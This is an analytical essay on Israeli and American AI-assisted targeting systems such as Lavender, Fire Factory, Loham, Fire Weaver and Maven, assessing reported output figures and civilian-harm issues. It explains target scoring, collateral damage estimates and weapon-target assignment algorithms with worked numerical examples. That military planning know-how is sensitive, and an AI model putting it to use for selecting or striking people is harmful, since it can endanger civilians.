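The Lavender system rates people as potential targets. Abraham (2024) revealed it in *Lavender*, an April 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call that drew on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Meyer (2024) summarises their account in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, but warns that his magazine, Fortune, could not verify it. The developers trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, including photographs, phone data and social connections. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 according to how many characteristics they shared with those members. People with high scores were listed as potential targets, and the list reportedly held as many as 37,000 names at one point.

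Other reporting supports parts of this. Three people told Dwoskin that Lavender, which dates from 2020, scored people on how likely they were to belong to a militant group. A person's score could rise if they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed address and phone number, or appeared in Hamas files. Intelligence veterans also confirmed to the London Review of Books that the tool was widely used. These accounts may share some sources, so they are not three fully independent confirmations, and the figure of 37,000 comes mainly from the officers who spoke to Abraham.

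The IDF rejects the central claim. It says Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. It also told The Guardian that it uses no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

That last denial is hard to reconcile with the army's earlier publicity. In a February 2023 presentation cited by Human Rights Watch, the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes that this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The denial could still be accurate if the army had since stopped using the tool, or if it uses "identifies" only for decisions made by people. But according to the officer responsible for the tool, the army did have a system that at least rated people by suspicion.

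The method in that presentation was *positive-unlabelled learning*. An ordinary classifier would learn from both confirmed members and confirmed non-members, but the service has only a list of people it believes to be members. Everyone else is unlabelled, since some of them are members it hasn't found. The program learns which characteristics are common among people on the list and searches for them in the rest of the population.

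In a standard version of the method, the program first estimates the chance that a person with a given set of characteristics is already on the list. If the list is a random sample of all members, then

chance of being on the list = *c* × chance of being a member,

where *c* is the share of all members whom the service already knows. Suppose that 20 percent of the people with a certain pattern of calls and contacts are on the list. If the service knows a quarter of all members, the chance that someone with this pattern is a member is 0.20 ÷ 0.25, or 80 percent. If it actually knows half of them, the answer is 40 percent. The data about the individual are the same in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from an estimate of how many members remain undiscovered.

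The assumption of a random sample is doubtful too. An intelligence service identifies members because they used telephones, had talkative friends or held a rank that attracted attention. A program that learns from them will be better at finding similar people than at finding careful ones. If the list includes people who don't belong on it, the program learns from them as well. Abraham's sources said that the training data included some civil defence workers. Nobody outside the army has published Lavender's formula, so it is impossible to say how well its developers handled these problems.

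A score becomes a list only when someone chooses a cut-off, and Human Rights Watch reports that officers set it. Imagine that 5,000 people score above 90 and 20,000 score above 75. Moving the cut-off from 90 to 75 produces 15,000 extra names in an afternoon, without a single new piece of intelligence. The reported 37,000 is thus partly a measure of how strict the officers were that day. It is higher than the roughly 30,000 Hamas members that +972 Magazine gives as Israel's estimate, but the list also covered Islamic Jihad, so the excess does not by itself show how many names were wrong. (Abraham's sources put the error rate at about one in ten.)

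An aircraft needs more than a name to attack a target. According to the NZ Herald, soldiers obtained current photographs of people in their homes, by a method that the source would not describe, and used facial recognition to match them with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database. The matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody was checking whether the man in the picture was still an active member.

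### What the output figures count

The best-known figures come from Aviv Kochavi, the chief of staff who set up the Targets Directorate. In an interview with the Israeli outlet Ynet, which The Jewish Press (2024) dates to 30 June 2023, he contrasted 50 targets a year with 100 a day. He had made a different comparison in a 2022 speech covered by the news site Israel Today. Other official or semi-official figures have different baselines.

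| Source | Before | After | What it counts | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kochavi, in +972 Magazine | 50 a year, at times | 100 a day | New targets in Gaza, during the 11-day war of May 2021 | About 730 times |
| Kochavi, in Israel Today | One year's output | The same in "a month or two" | Targets identified, depending on the front | 6 to 12 times |
| The Jerusalem Post | 10 in 10 days | About 100 in 10 days | Targets that the unit finds and approves | 10 times |
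| The Jerusalem Post | 24 hours | 3 minutes | Time to "incriminate" one new target | 480 times |
| Ynetnews | No figure | 150 a day | Average production in the first weeks of the 2023 war | Unknown |

The 730-fold increase compares a slow peacetime year with a war. Kochavi said only that there had been times when Gaza yielded 50 targets a year, so that figure is a low point and covers a single front. In a war, analysts work around the clock, and the enemy reveals its positions by firing from them. Even at 100 a day, 11 days would have yielded 1,100 new targets, fewer than the 1,500 Israel attacked in that war. In a talk at Tel Aviv University, a commander from Unit 8200 credited data science with 450 of the targets hit, or about 41 a day. This is lower than Kochavi's figure, but it covers targets hit, whereas he was counting new targets.

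"A month" is also only part of what he said in 2022. He said "a month or two, depending on the arena", so the twelvefold increase was the top of a range.

The Jerusalem Post's tenfold figure is probably the most useful, because it compares the same unit doing the same work and includes approval. It also helps to interpret the jump from 24 hours to three minutes. If software really had made the whole job 480 times faster, the same staff should have produced 480 times as many targets. They produced ten times as many. Suppose that each target also needs *r* hours of work that software didn't speed up, and that staffing stayed constant. A tenfold gain then requires

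(24 + *r*) ÷ (0.05 + *r*) = 10,

since three minutes is 0.05 hours. This gives *r* ≈ 2.6 hours. On these assumptions, the joining of evidence has almost vanished from the timetable and nearly all the remaining time goes on other work. The sum is rough, because some of the original 24 hours may have been waiting, but it suggests that further improvements to the same software would add little.

The wartime figures are hard to reconcile. Ynetnews reported in early November 2023 that the directorate was producing 150 targets a day and had tripled a bank of several thousand since the war began. Four weeks at that rate would add about 4,200 targets. But if the tripled bank held the 12,000 targets in the article's headline, it must have grown from 4,000 by 8,000, almost twice that number. The daily average may have left out targets from other units, or the article may have mixed targets identified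 with targets struck.

Either way, the directorate was not keeping up with the air force. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, or nearly 430 a day. The target bank ran low again during the war, according to Dwoskin, and the IDF turned to Gospel to refill it. Earlier in 2023, the officer in charge of the bank had told The Jerusalem Post that Israel could now generate targets faster than it attacked them, which may have been true of the short operations he had in mind.

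### Software, staff and standards

Almost all of these numbers come from the army that built the system, and the army attributes the gains to AI. The Guardian's December 2023 report, reprinted on OODA Loop, says the IDF has made "bold but unverifiable claims" about technology before. At least three other changes happened at about the same time as the gains.

The first was in staffing, because the Targets Directorate brought scattered personnel together. In 2023, the Jerusalem Post found 200 trained targeting soldiers at one site. Their average age was 24 or 25, and they had completed an intensive three-month course. Previously, the air force might receive a target by telephone, write it down by hand and type it into its own system. Ending that practice saves a lot of time and requires no machine learning. In the first weeks of the Gaza war, about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre day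 and night. Other units also took up targeting. The reservist who spoke to the London Review of Books had volunteered for a passive surveillance unit that became a targeting unit as soon as the war began.

His unit also shows how an army can draw new targets from old files. Its soldiers had been watching people in Gaza, many of whom had no part in Hamas's military operations, and those people now became possible targets. The army reportedly held files on most potential targets in Gaza, including homes, with an estimate of civilian deaths for each. When commanders raised the number of deaths they would accept, files that had been unusable the week before became usable, which raised the count of "targets" without any new discovery.

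Looser criteria had a similar effect. A security official told +972 Magazine that in earlier operations his colleagues did not regularly mark the homes of junior Hamas members, but could now mark the home of any military operative. Dwoskin's sources said that at the start of the war the army cut the number of pieces of human-derived intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one. Of the 2,687 targets that Israel bombed in the first five days, 1,329 were power targets. One source recalled orders to look for high-rises in which half a floor had some connection to Hamas, and high-rises can be found without advanced software. The army says that all its attacks on power targets had a legitimate military target.

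The effects of these changes multiply. If an agency doubles its analysts' working hours and halves the work that each file requires, its output rises fourfold without any new software. Software that makes the remaining work two and a half times faster then brings the total increase to tenfold. An outsider who sees only the tenfold increase can't tell how much each change contributed.

Noah Sylvia, a research fellow at RUSI, doubted the more dramatic descriptions of Gospel from the start. He argued that a system that created targets by itself would have to accept data in many formats, judge how reliable each item was, combine it with existing records and produce a usable file, perhaps with an estimate of civilian deaths. That would put it far ahead of anything else in military service. He also thought that commanders would want several people to cross-check the results, which would use up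 some of the time saved. He thought it much more likely that the software sorted intelligence and pointed to areas of interest, while people created the targets. That would still speed up production.

About nine months into the war, he partly changed his mind. In his second commentary for RUSI, he wrote that the reports on Lavender had challenged many assumptions, and that the number of targets struck suggested that people were not fully creating each one, or at least not analysing it thoroughly. Looser criteria and old files could also explain the large number of strikes, so it is stronger evidence of thin analysis than of sophisticated software.

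Software probably accounted for a large part of the gain in searching and joining records. Kochavi said in 2022 that the directorate had needed almost no new sensors, and the tenfold figure dates from before the wartime changes in the rules. But that figure also reflects the move to a single site and a deliberate shift to less important people. The Jerusalem Post reported that analysts would now follow up a vague clue about a low-level militant near a small "green and orange wall", which previously would not have been worth their time. The case that software explains the wartime totals is much weaker. One member of the directorate told +972 Magazine that the staff worked from a checklist, had no time to look deeply into a target, and felt that their superiors judged them by the number they produced.

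### The bank for Iran

Israel built its next large target bank for Iran, more than a thousand kilometres away. The two countries had fought a 12-day war in June 2025, and Israeli military intelligence expected another. In March 2026, about a week into the new war, an unnamed military source told Ynetnews that the number of Iranian targets had grown by "hundreds of percent" since the June war. Hundreds of people worked on the bank. They were split into teams, each with analysts from several intelligence units, and each team covered one category, such as missile stockpiles, senior commanders or institutions of the regime.

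The source gave no starting figure, so the growth could mean several hundred additional targets or many thousand. Some of the growth was replacement, because Iran moved headquarters, weapons components, missile sites and senior officials after the 2025 war, and analysts had to find them again. Planners also widened their criteria to include regime and internal security targets that had not interested them in 2025. The source did not credit AI with the increase, and the article stresses manpower and the many months teams had spent on the list.

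Iran's precautions also made target entries go out of date sooner. Officials kept moving their meetings, though the source claimed that poor coordination revealed several of the new locations. A meeting room is a fixed site, but it may be worth attacking for only an hour or two. During the fighting, the teams therefore switched to a wartime organisation called the Target Center, which kept updating entries, sometimes until shortly before a strike.

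AI appears much more prominently in Ynetnews' *The first AI war*, an article from the same month about both the Israeli and the American campaigns. It cites foreign reports that Israel used Gospel and Lavender again in Iran, but its descriptions of the two systems come from the earlier reporting on Gaza. The Israeli military said senior officers reviewed each target individually.

The newer element was the use of general-purpose vision and language models. A vision model labels what is in a picture. The American system Maven scans thousands of hours of drone video for vehicles, people and types of weapons, and flags them for an operator. These labels suit moving objects because they are available while the object is still in view, but they can't establish whose vehicle it is. Ynetnews relays a Financial Times report of a slower use of video, in which Israel broke into nearly all of Tehran's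 traffic cameras and algorithms used the footage to work out the duty schedules and commuting routes of senior officials' bodyguards. The bodyguards' habits can then be used to locate an official who is too careful to carry a phone.

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used language models, mainly Anthropic's Claude, to summarise raw intelligence from hundreds or thousands of sources. Ynetnews reports that the models also produced "operational directives", but gives no example. Summarising is a smaller task than choosing targets, but it affects what an analyst believes. If an informant thinks the rockets may have left the workshop and the summary reads "rockets at workshop", the analyst will be more confident that the rockets are there than the evidence justifies.

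The article also repeats a Times of London comparison in which identifying targets required a unit of 2,000 soldiers during the invasion of Iraq and 20 in Iran. It doesn't specify what the 20 did or how many targets they handled. Israel had hundreds of people adding to its bank of Iranian targets, and its head of military intelligence had shown the American agencies an unprecedented range of targets before the war. Israel may therefore have done a good part of the 20 soldiers' work for them.

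## How weapons are matched to targets

Hvylya, citing The Economist, reports that when Israeli and American officers prepared the 2026 campaign against Iran, the Israelis brought a bank of thousands of targets and had already picked munitions for each one. Israel had therefore done part of the fire factory's work before the war started. Planners can choose a bomb months ahead because the choice depends on features such as the thickness of a concrete roof, which rarely change. Most of the remaining decisions have to wait until the day of the strike, because they depend on which aircraft can fly and who is likely to be near the building.

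### The bomb and its surroundings

Planners call the choice of weapon *weaponeering*. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) define it in their joint targeting manual as working out how much of a particular weapon would produce the desired effect on a particular target. Specialists enter the target's size, shape and hardness, the damage the commander wants, and delivery details such as the aircraft's altitude and the bomb's angle of fall. A computer model then predicts how well each weapon would work, or how many the force would need.

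For the tyre workshop, the model might give a large bomb a 95 percent chance of destroying the rockets and a small one an 80 percent chance. The small bomb itself would do less damage to the flat upstairs, but the forty rockets could also explode, and the damage estimate has to include that. Planners normally ask for several such solutions, ranked by effectiveness, and each needs its own estimate of the damage to the surroundings.

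Analysts also estimate the chance that the aircraft will break down, meet bad weather or run into air defences before it reaches the release point, and they may have to combine this with the weapon's own probability of success. The probabilities multiply, as with the links of Assault Breaker. If a bomb works 90 percent of the time and the aircraft reaches the release point 85 percent of the time, the attack succeeds about 77 percent of the time. The weapons data are nominal, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that squadrons may have newer or more specific figures.

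Damage estimation works in levels. Van Hoofstat's (2017) slides on targeting show distances that shrink from 500 metres at the first level to 20 metres at the fourth. The fifth level is an estimate of casualties. One of her sample files is for a headquarters in Tripoli, with an ordinary Mk-82 bomb as the weapon. It lists the figures 250 and 12, apparently the expected casualties by day and by night, and the instruction "Night time attack only".

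In that file, changing the hour of the attack cuts the estimate by about 95 percent with the same bomb. The hour with the lowest estimate differs between buildings, because an office empties at night, when the family above the tyre workshop is home. A planning program therefore needs a damage figure for each combination of target, weapon and time, rather than one fixed figure per target.

The estimate informs the commander's decision, including the legal judgement of proportionality, but does not settle it. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, an American commander may not decide "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". Above a certain level of expected harm, the secretary of defense or the president makes the decision.

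### Aircraft, hours and airspace

Once planners have workable weapons for each target, they must decide what will carry them. In *The Navy's Tactical Aircraft Strike Planning Process*, Menner treats this as a separate area of work on American aircraft carriers, alongside weaponeering. Planners put together packages of strike aircraft and supporting aircraft, such as refuelling tankers, then work out the timing and order of the attacks. They must also keep friendly forces out of each other's way, which the military calls deconfliction, because a bomb may fall through airspace that another aircraft is using or hit a building that ground troops are advancing on.

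These practical matters can override the order of importance. A force may attack a minor radar site before a major headquarters because the tanker is nearby at noon, or because the aircraft must pass the radar to reach the headquarters. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that a force might not attack its targets in priority order.

The American planning cycle is still slow. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* allows 72 to 96 hours to prepare a daily tasking order, followed by 24 hours to carry it out. That is longer than the 48 hours of 1991, though the two figures may not be measured from the same starting point. Five orders are usually in progress at once, at stages ranging from setting objectives to assessment.

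When a target appears after the order has gone out, the air force can use an aircraft already on call, like the bomber over Baghdad in 2003, or divert one from a less important target, which then goes unattacked. Such targets have been common in Israel's recent wars. A former senior officer told The Jerusalem Post that on some days Israeli forces had 400 new targets and hit half of them the same day. At that rate, the forces have to keep reassigning weapons while they carry out the earlier plan.

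### The assignment problem

Mathematicians have a simplified version of this work, the *weapon-target assignment problem*. Each target has a value, and each weapon has a known probability of destroying each target. The task is to assign the weapons so that the expected value of the surviving targets is as small as possible:

minimise the sum, over all targets, of *value* × *probability that the target survives*.

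A target attacked by several weapons survives only if all of them fail. If each weapon succeeds or fails independently of the others, the target's probability of survival is the product of the weapons' probabilities of failure.

Suppose there are two weapons and two targets. Weapon A destroys target 1 with probability 0.8 and target 2 with probability 0.6. Weapon B destroys either target with probability 0.5. Target 1 is worth 10 and target 2 is worth 6. If A attacks target 1 and B attacks target 2, the expected value destroyed is 0.8 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 11. If both attack target 1, it survives with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the expected value destroyed is 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is less than with the split attack.

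Now suppose target 1 is worth 40, and nothing else changes.

| Plan | Expected value destroyed if target 1 is worth 10 | Expected value destroyed if target 1 is worth 40 |
|---|---|---|
| A on target 1, B on target 2 | 11 | 35 |
| Both on target 1 | 9 | 36 |
| A on target 2, B on target 1 | 8.6 | 23.6 |
| Both on target 2 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

Both weapons should now go to target 1. Adding B there raises the chance of destroying it by 0.1, which is worth 4 when the target's value is 40, whereas B would gain only 3 against target 2. The best plan changes when the value of target 1 passes 30. An analyst who raises that value from 25 to 35 therefore moves B from target 2 to target 1, perhaps without ever seeing the strike plan.

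### Finding a good plan in time

With two weapons and two targets, there are four plans to compare. With 20 weapons and 10 targets, each weapon can go to any of the ten targets, so there are 10²⁰ plans. A computer that checked a billion plans every second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all. If the planners may also hold weapons back, the number of plans is nearly seven times as large.

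Matching weapons to targets becomes hard when several weapons can attack the same target, because each weapon's contribution then depends on where the others go. In the first version of the example, B adds 5 if it attacks target 1 alone, but only 1 if A is attacking it too. A large number of options doesn't make the problem hard by itself. If each of 20 weapons had to go to a different one of 20 targets, there would be about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to assign them, but a standard method would find the best almost at once because each pairing would have a fixed value.

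Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the general problem is NP-complete. This means no known method always finds the best plan without the computing time growing unmanageably as the problem gets larger, and most experts doubt that one exists. Some special cases are easier. *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014), which is mainly about a related problem with uses in handling hazardous materials, gives a method that gets as close to the best plan as the user likes in a manageable time if the number of targets is fixed. If all the weapons are identical, a simple step-by-step method finds the best plan.

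Exact methods save time by discarding whole groups of plans when the computer can show that none of them would beat the best plan so far. This works for small problems. For larger ones, a common approach is the greedy method, which repeatedly makes the single assignment that adds the most value. In the example, it first assigns A to target 1, for a gain of 8. Assigning B to the same target would add only 1, while assigning it to target 2 would add 3, so the method chooses target 2 and reaches the best plan in two steps.

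The greedy method can also go wrong by using a flexible weapon too early. Suppose both targets are worth 10, and A can reach both targets, but B can reach only target 1. The method still sends A to target 1 first, because 8 is the largest gain available. B can then add only 1, for a total of 9. Sending A to target 2 and B to target 1 would have given 6 + 5 = 11.

Other programs start with complete plans, then alter and combine them over many rounds, keeping the better ones. *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025) runs this kind of search on graphics processors, on the grounds that military users typically need an answer within a few seconds. That deadline makes sense for shooting down missiles, but a staff planning the next day's air raids has more time.

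Drones or ships may have no central computer to do the search. In *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026), each platform has information only about its own weapons and the targets. Each platform bids the extra value that one of its weapons would add, and the platforms pass bids to one another until they agree on which to accept. They can accept several bids at once if the bids don't conflict. In simulations, the method produced better plans than two earlier methods and needed less communication, which matters because radio transmissions can reveal a platform's position.

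Plans can also adapt to results during the attack. Suppose a force has two bombs, each with a 50 percent chance of destroying a target. Dropping both at once gives a 75 percent chance of success. Dropping one, checking the result and dropping the second only if necessary gives the same chance but uses 1.5 bombs on average. The saving depends on a quick and correct battle damage assessment.

For most purposes, a plan close to the best is probably good enough, because the inputs are so uncertain. When target 1 is worth 40, concentrating both weapons beats splitting them by 36 to 35. But if B's real chance against target 2 is 0.7 instead of 0.5, splitting gives 36.2 and is the better plan. Correcting that error would require more information about the bomb or the building rather than a better algorithm.

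### What the values include

The probabilities in the assignment problem come mostly from weapons specialists, but the target values depend on the intelligence factory. Analysts decide whether a building is a headquarters or an occasional meeting place, and the planning software uses the resulting priority.

The formula also assumes that the target's file is correct. If there is a 30 percent chance that the rockets have left the workshop, a target worth 10 has an expected value of 7. Adding bombs to make the building's destruction more likely doesn't reduce that 30 percent chance. Wrong coordinates cause a similar problem, because they make all the weapons miss together, whereas the textbook calculation treats the misses as independent.

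Civilian harm affects the plan only if somebody enters it as a penalty or a limit. In the first version of the example, splitting the weapons scored 11 and sending both to target 1 scored 9. Suppose weapon B would endanger people living beside target 2, and the planners subtract a penalty for this. The split plan still scores higher with a penalty of 1, but a penalty of 3 reduces its score to 8, and B goes to target 1 instead. The outcome therefore depends on how heavily somebody chooses to weigh civilian harm against military value.

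Planners could avoid the exchange rate by excluding every attack whose casualty estimate is above a certain number and letting the software choose among the rest. But the software would then score an attack just below the limit the same as an otherwise identical attack that endangers nobody. If commanders raise the limit, as they reportedly did in Gaza, the software will select the newly permitted attacks whenever they improve the score, even slightly.

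Under NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), a commander who can choose between targets that offer a similar military advantage should attack the one with the least risk of collateral damage. This rule works as a tie-breaker, so how much it protects civilians depends on how broadly commanders interpret "similar". The United States entered a reservation to the wording.

Mammadov and colleagues write in their introduction that advanced assignment algorithms minimise collateral damage. Their formula adds the value of the surviving targets to the cost of the weapons, and has no term for harm to civilians. A plan that scores better on this formula might reduce that harm as a side effect, for instance by using fewer bombs, but it might equally use a bigger bomb because it is cheap and likely to work.

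*Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) treats the cost of weapons as a second objective beside damage to the enemy. The computer then looks for plans that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on the other. The same mathematics could give commanders a better way to weigh civilian harm, by making it the second objective. A commander could see, for example, that the most destructive plan scores 11 for damage with an estimated 20 civilian casualties, while another scores 10 with an estimated 2. The commander could then choose between them, whereas a single combined score would hide that choice.

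### Fire Factory

Fire Factory is the Israeli program most obviously connected to this problem. According to Bloomberg Law, it uses data about targets the military has already approved to calculate munition loads, rank thousands of targets, assign them to aircraft and drones, and propose a schedule. These are the main jobs of the second production line. The IDF has not published the program's formula, so it is unclear whether the program solves anything like the textbook problem, or whether it counts civilian harm against a possible assignment.

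A colonel identified as "Uri", from the army's information technology division, told Bloomberg that work that used to take hours now took minutes, plus a few more for human review. The Jerusalem Post, which relays the remark, doesn't report how large the plans were. A few minutes may be enough to check a raid on five buildings, but with hundreds of targets a reviewer would only have time to check the totals and look for obvious mistakes, not to reconsider each pairing of weapon and target.

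Other accounts give Fire Factory a different role. In *Targeting Tomorrow*, an article from AFCEA, an American association for military communications, the Hebrew University lecturer Tal Mimran described three programs that work in sequence. In his account, Alchemist collects information, Fire Factory evaluates it and sorts it into categories that might point to threats or targets, and Gospel turns the result into possible targets. That would put Fire Factory in the intelligence factory, before there is an approved target to schedule.

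Mimran also gives an account much closer to Bloomberg's in *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield*, written with Dahan. It lists the program's functions as calculating ammunition, proposing timelines, and prioritising and allocating targets. It classifies the program as a mixture of target development and capabilities analysis, the second and third phases of the targeting cycle. This doesn't quite fit the list, because in the American version of the cycle, calculating ammunition belongs to the third phase, but assigning forces and settling the timing belong to the fourth.

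The Jerusalem Post uses "Fire Factory" in a third sense, for the platform behind the target bank itself. In retelling Bloomberg's report, Ynetnews' *IDF uses AI in airstrikes, report* also replaced "military-approved targets" with "data from previous attacks". A program that schedules approved targets needs a current list, while one that uses data from earlier attacks might be learning which weapons worked, or copying old habits.

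Bloomberg's description is the most convincing, because it is based on interviews with Israeli officers and largely agrees with Mimran's written account. The name might also cover several connected programs, or have meant different things in different units, which would explain how an informed person could describe it in two ways. Either way, it would be unwise to cite Fire Factory as proof that one program both finds targets and plans the attacks on them.

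### Loham

There is less disagreement about Loham, a newer Israeli system, although most of the information comes from one officer. Colonel Rotem Bashi commands Matzpen, the army's largest software development unit, which manages Loham. In Ynetnews' *Seconds that save lives*, he calls it the core system the air force relies on to plan strikes. It links the target bank to the available aircraft, munitions, fuel and ground forces, so that planners can organize waves of hundreds of aircraft. Pilots receive the finished plan through the system as a mission.

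Loham took years to develop and was first used in operations during Israel's war with Iran in June 2025. By the 2026 war, according to Bashi, it was more mature and more headquarters were using it. Its job overlaps a good deal with Fire Factory's, since both systems match approved targets with aircraft and weapons. It is unclear whether Loham replaced Fire Factory, includes it or was developed separately.

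Adding fuel constraints makes the textbook version more useful. Over Gaza, an aircraft can reach almost any target and still have fuel to wait. A bomber making the long flight to Iran needs a place in the refuelling schedule, however well its bombs suit the target. Two assignments that are each possible alone may be impossible together because they need the same tanker at the same time.

At one point in the 2026 campaign, the IDF counted more than 800 airstrikes on Iran with about 16,000 munitions, according to The Jerusalem Post. That is roughly 20 munitions per airstrike, so the IDF was probably counting each raid by a group of aircraft as one airstrike. An average raid therefore involved as many weapons as the example with 10²⁰ assignments, though many of the bombs would have been identical, which makes the calculation easier.

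Matzpen's other planning system, Gantt-IT, manages the timetable across the whole army. It supplies data to a shared command display so that aircraft don't strike a place Israeli troops have entered and two units don't attack the same objective at once. Officers used to coordinate this by telephone. The timetable can't help if a unit moves without reporting it. Bashi told The Jerusalem Post that friendly fire still happens, but that the cause is now more often that soldiers under attack have no time to use the data than that they don't know where other units are.

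In the same interview, which calls the system LOCHEM, Bashi said that Matzpen's applications had "helped decide priorities" in the war. The newspaper asked how this had affected the ranking of some 2,600 military-industrial targets and 2,200 targets connected with the Iranian regime, but he declined to give specifics. Those details might have shown whether the program only schedules attacks using the target values it receives or also adjusts those values. If it adjusts them, it helps decide what the force attacks first, and may leave some targets out altogether when aircraft run short.

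### Fire Weaver

Fire Weaver matches weapons to targets on a smaller scale, for ground combat. The Israeli arms company Rafael developed it with the defence ministry and the army, which ordered it for its armoured brigades. It connects sensors and weapons in a network and picks a shooter for each target. According to Mimran and Dahan, the choice depends on location, line of sight, effectiveness and available ammunition. Army Technology reports that soldiers can see the system's information in their weapon sights, whereas most command systems are for headquarters.

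For example, a drone operator might find an anti-tank team behind a wall when three friendly tanks and a mortar are in range. One tank has a clear view but only two shells left, while the mortar can fire over the wall but is less accurate. The software compares all four weapons and proposes one. With so few options, the mathematics is trivial. The software saves time mostly by sending the target's position directly to the gunner, so that nobody has to describe it over the radio.

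Cranny-Evans reports in *IDF orders Fire Weaver network fire control system* that a battalion command post must still approve the engagement, and that the operators of the sensor and the weapon must both consent. Rafael's representative said the sequence takes five seconds, but it is unclear whether this includes the command post's approval. If it does, the officer there has time to notice a serious conflict with his own troops' positions, but hardly time to ask the drone operator what he has seen.

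Choosing the best shooter for each target as it appears also has the greedy method's weakness, because it can use up ammunition needed for later targets. The tank with the clearest view of the first anti-tank team may be the only one that can see the second. If that tank has only two shells, firing at the first team may leave it with too few for the second.

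## How the two halves are connected

Fire Weaver can pass a target from a drone operator to a tank gunner in seconds because both belong to the same force, watch the same few streets and use the same manufacturer's equipment. The link is less direct for a rocket store in a target bank. An analyst in military intelligence may have opened its file months before the attack, and the squadron that flies the attack may not know who the analyst is. Armed forces connect intelligence analysts to the units that strike in several ways, and the word "integrated" in a press release can mean any of them.

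### Four degrees of connection

The simplest connection is a *list handed over*. Analysts finish the file on the tyre workshop, and somebody emails it to the air force or reads it out. Israel worked like this when air force staff took down targets by telephone and typed them into their own system. The typist may get a coordinate wrong, but can also notice something odd and ask about it. The main weakness is that corrections don't reach the air force automatically. If the group moves the rockets on Tuesday and the analyst corrects the file, the air force still has Monday's copy until somebody passes on the change.

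With a *shared database*, both factories work on the same entry in the same format, so the planner sees any correction at once. The services first have to agree on details such as whether a base with twelve buildings counts as one target or twelve. If one service records height above sea level and another records height above the ground, a shared database will spread the resulting errors faster than telephone calls did.

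In *automatic pairing*, software proposes a weapon for each new target as it arrives. This requires current data about the force's own aircraft, fuel and munitions as well as good data about the enemy. An officer reviews the proposal, which a planner previously had to draw up.

In a *closed loop*, the results of strikes create new targets, so the fire factory becomes a source for the intelligence factory. After the attack on the workshop, for example, a drone films two men driving a lorry from the ruins to a barn, and software opens an entry for the barn. A mistake about one target can also lead to a mistake about the next. If the workshop only ever held tyres, the barn is now a suspected rocket store because a lorry carrying tyres drove there.

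The degree of connection between the two halves does not determine who approves a strike. A commander can study every proposal in a closed loop or sign a typed list without reading it. A force may also use several degrees of connection at once, with automatic pairing for an anti-tank team and a list for a bunker that only ministers may decide to attack.

### One language for targets

Israel's ground forces, air force, navy and military intelligence used to handle their targets separately. According to JNS's *Behind the scenes of the IDF’s war drill*, a department for digital processes got them to agree on a standard "language" for describing targets that they could all use on their command networks. The army tested the results in Chariots of Fire, a month-long exercise in 2022. By then, JNS reports, every target passed through a digital "fire cycle", and the air force could attack a target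 as soon as military intelligence detected it.

The two halves were connected by a shared database and software that automated some of the pairing of targets with weapons. The software helped choose who would fire and with what ammunition, and looked for the weapon that would do the least harm to any civilians nearby while still hitting the target. A battalion commander could also send a request directly to fighter jets instead of radioing it up the chain of command. This saved time, but it bypassed people who might have known about another unit in the area.

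Colonel Eli Birenbaum, who was in charge of the architecture of these networks, called the method of choosing a weapon a "firepower tender". Once a system such as Fire Weaver confirms a target, it issues a tender, and the network selects the best-placed tank, helicopter or other unit. In JNS's *IDF is undergoing a digital transformation*, Birenbaum says that sending target data from ground troops to the air force used to take tens of minutes and now takes seconds, after which the time to impact is "determined only by physics".

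Somebody still has to approve the attack, and an aircraft with a suitable bomb has to be within reach. The army's publicity picture of its Circle of Fire system shows a screen with a green button marked "approve attack". The claimed reduction from tens of minutes to seconds therefore applies to sending data, and the officer can take as long as the situation allows to press the button. The picture doesn't show whether the officer is approving the target, the choice of weapon or both.

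Birenbaum thought people were a bigger obstacle than algorithms, because a battalion commander has to understand why he should trust a machine's advice. The army's later systems mostly try to give such commanders more information.

*Maestro* is the most general of these systems. It collects information from across the IDF so that the air force, intelligence, regional commands and the General Staff see the same picture of the battlefield. During the 2026 war, its developers added the fire plan to that picture and connected Maestro to *Panorama*, an Intelligence Directorate system that shows what the army's collectors are gathering. *Gantt-IT*, the army-wide timetable, supplies its schedule. Colonel Rotem Bashi, whose unit builds Maestro, described the result to Ynetnews as a comprehensive tool for planning and controlling operations.

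When collection and strikes appear on one screen, a planner who sees that a bomb will hit the workshop at two o'clock can check whether a drone will be overhead at five past. Without the drone, there may be no good battle damage assessment. Bashi said that the army also has AI tools that support this assessment, but he did not claim that they open new target entries by themselves. With these systems and Loham, which matches approved targets with aircraft, Israel has clearly reached automatic pairing and may be part of the way to a closed loop.

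The same unit built a link to the American forces. According to Ynetnews, its software "translators" let each side's systems take location data from the other's, so a group of fighters that an American drone finds in Iran can appear on an Israeli pilot's display. The software only converts data between formats, so the pilot may not learn of any doubts the American analyst had about the position.

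CTech's *Israel expands AI-driven warfare with $100 million Elbit deal* reports on contracts with the arms company Elbit for a new generation of the army's networks, which should shorten the time from detection to attack across all the services. The new networks build on Tzayad, Elbit's existing command system for ground troops. In Ynetnews' *The bots struck at dawn*, an Elbit executive claims that with Tzayad and a drone, it takes less than a minute to detect an enemy truck and ask an operator whether to strike it. He was describing his own company's product, and a truck in plain view is the easiest case.

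### Maven

The *Maven Smart System* is the American system that comes closest to combining both factories in one program. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to have software search drone video for objects of interest. Google worked on the project but did not renew its contract after thousands of employees protested in 2018, according to RTÉ's *'Tech bros are going to war'* (2026). The data-analysis company Palantir now supplies the system.

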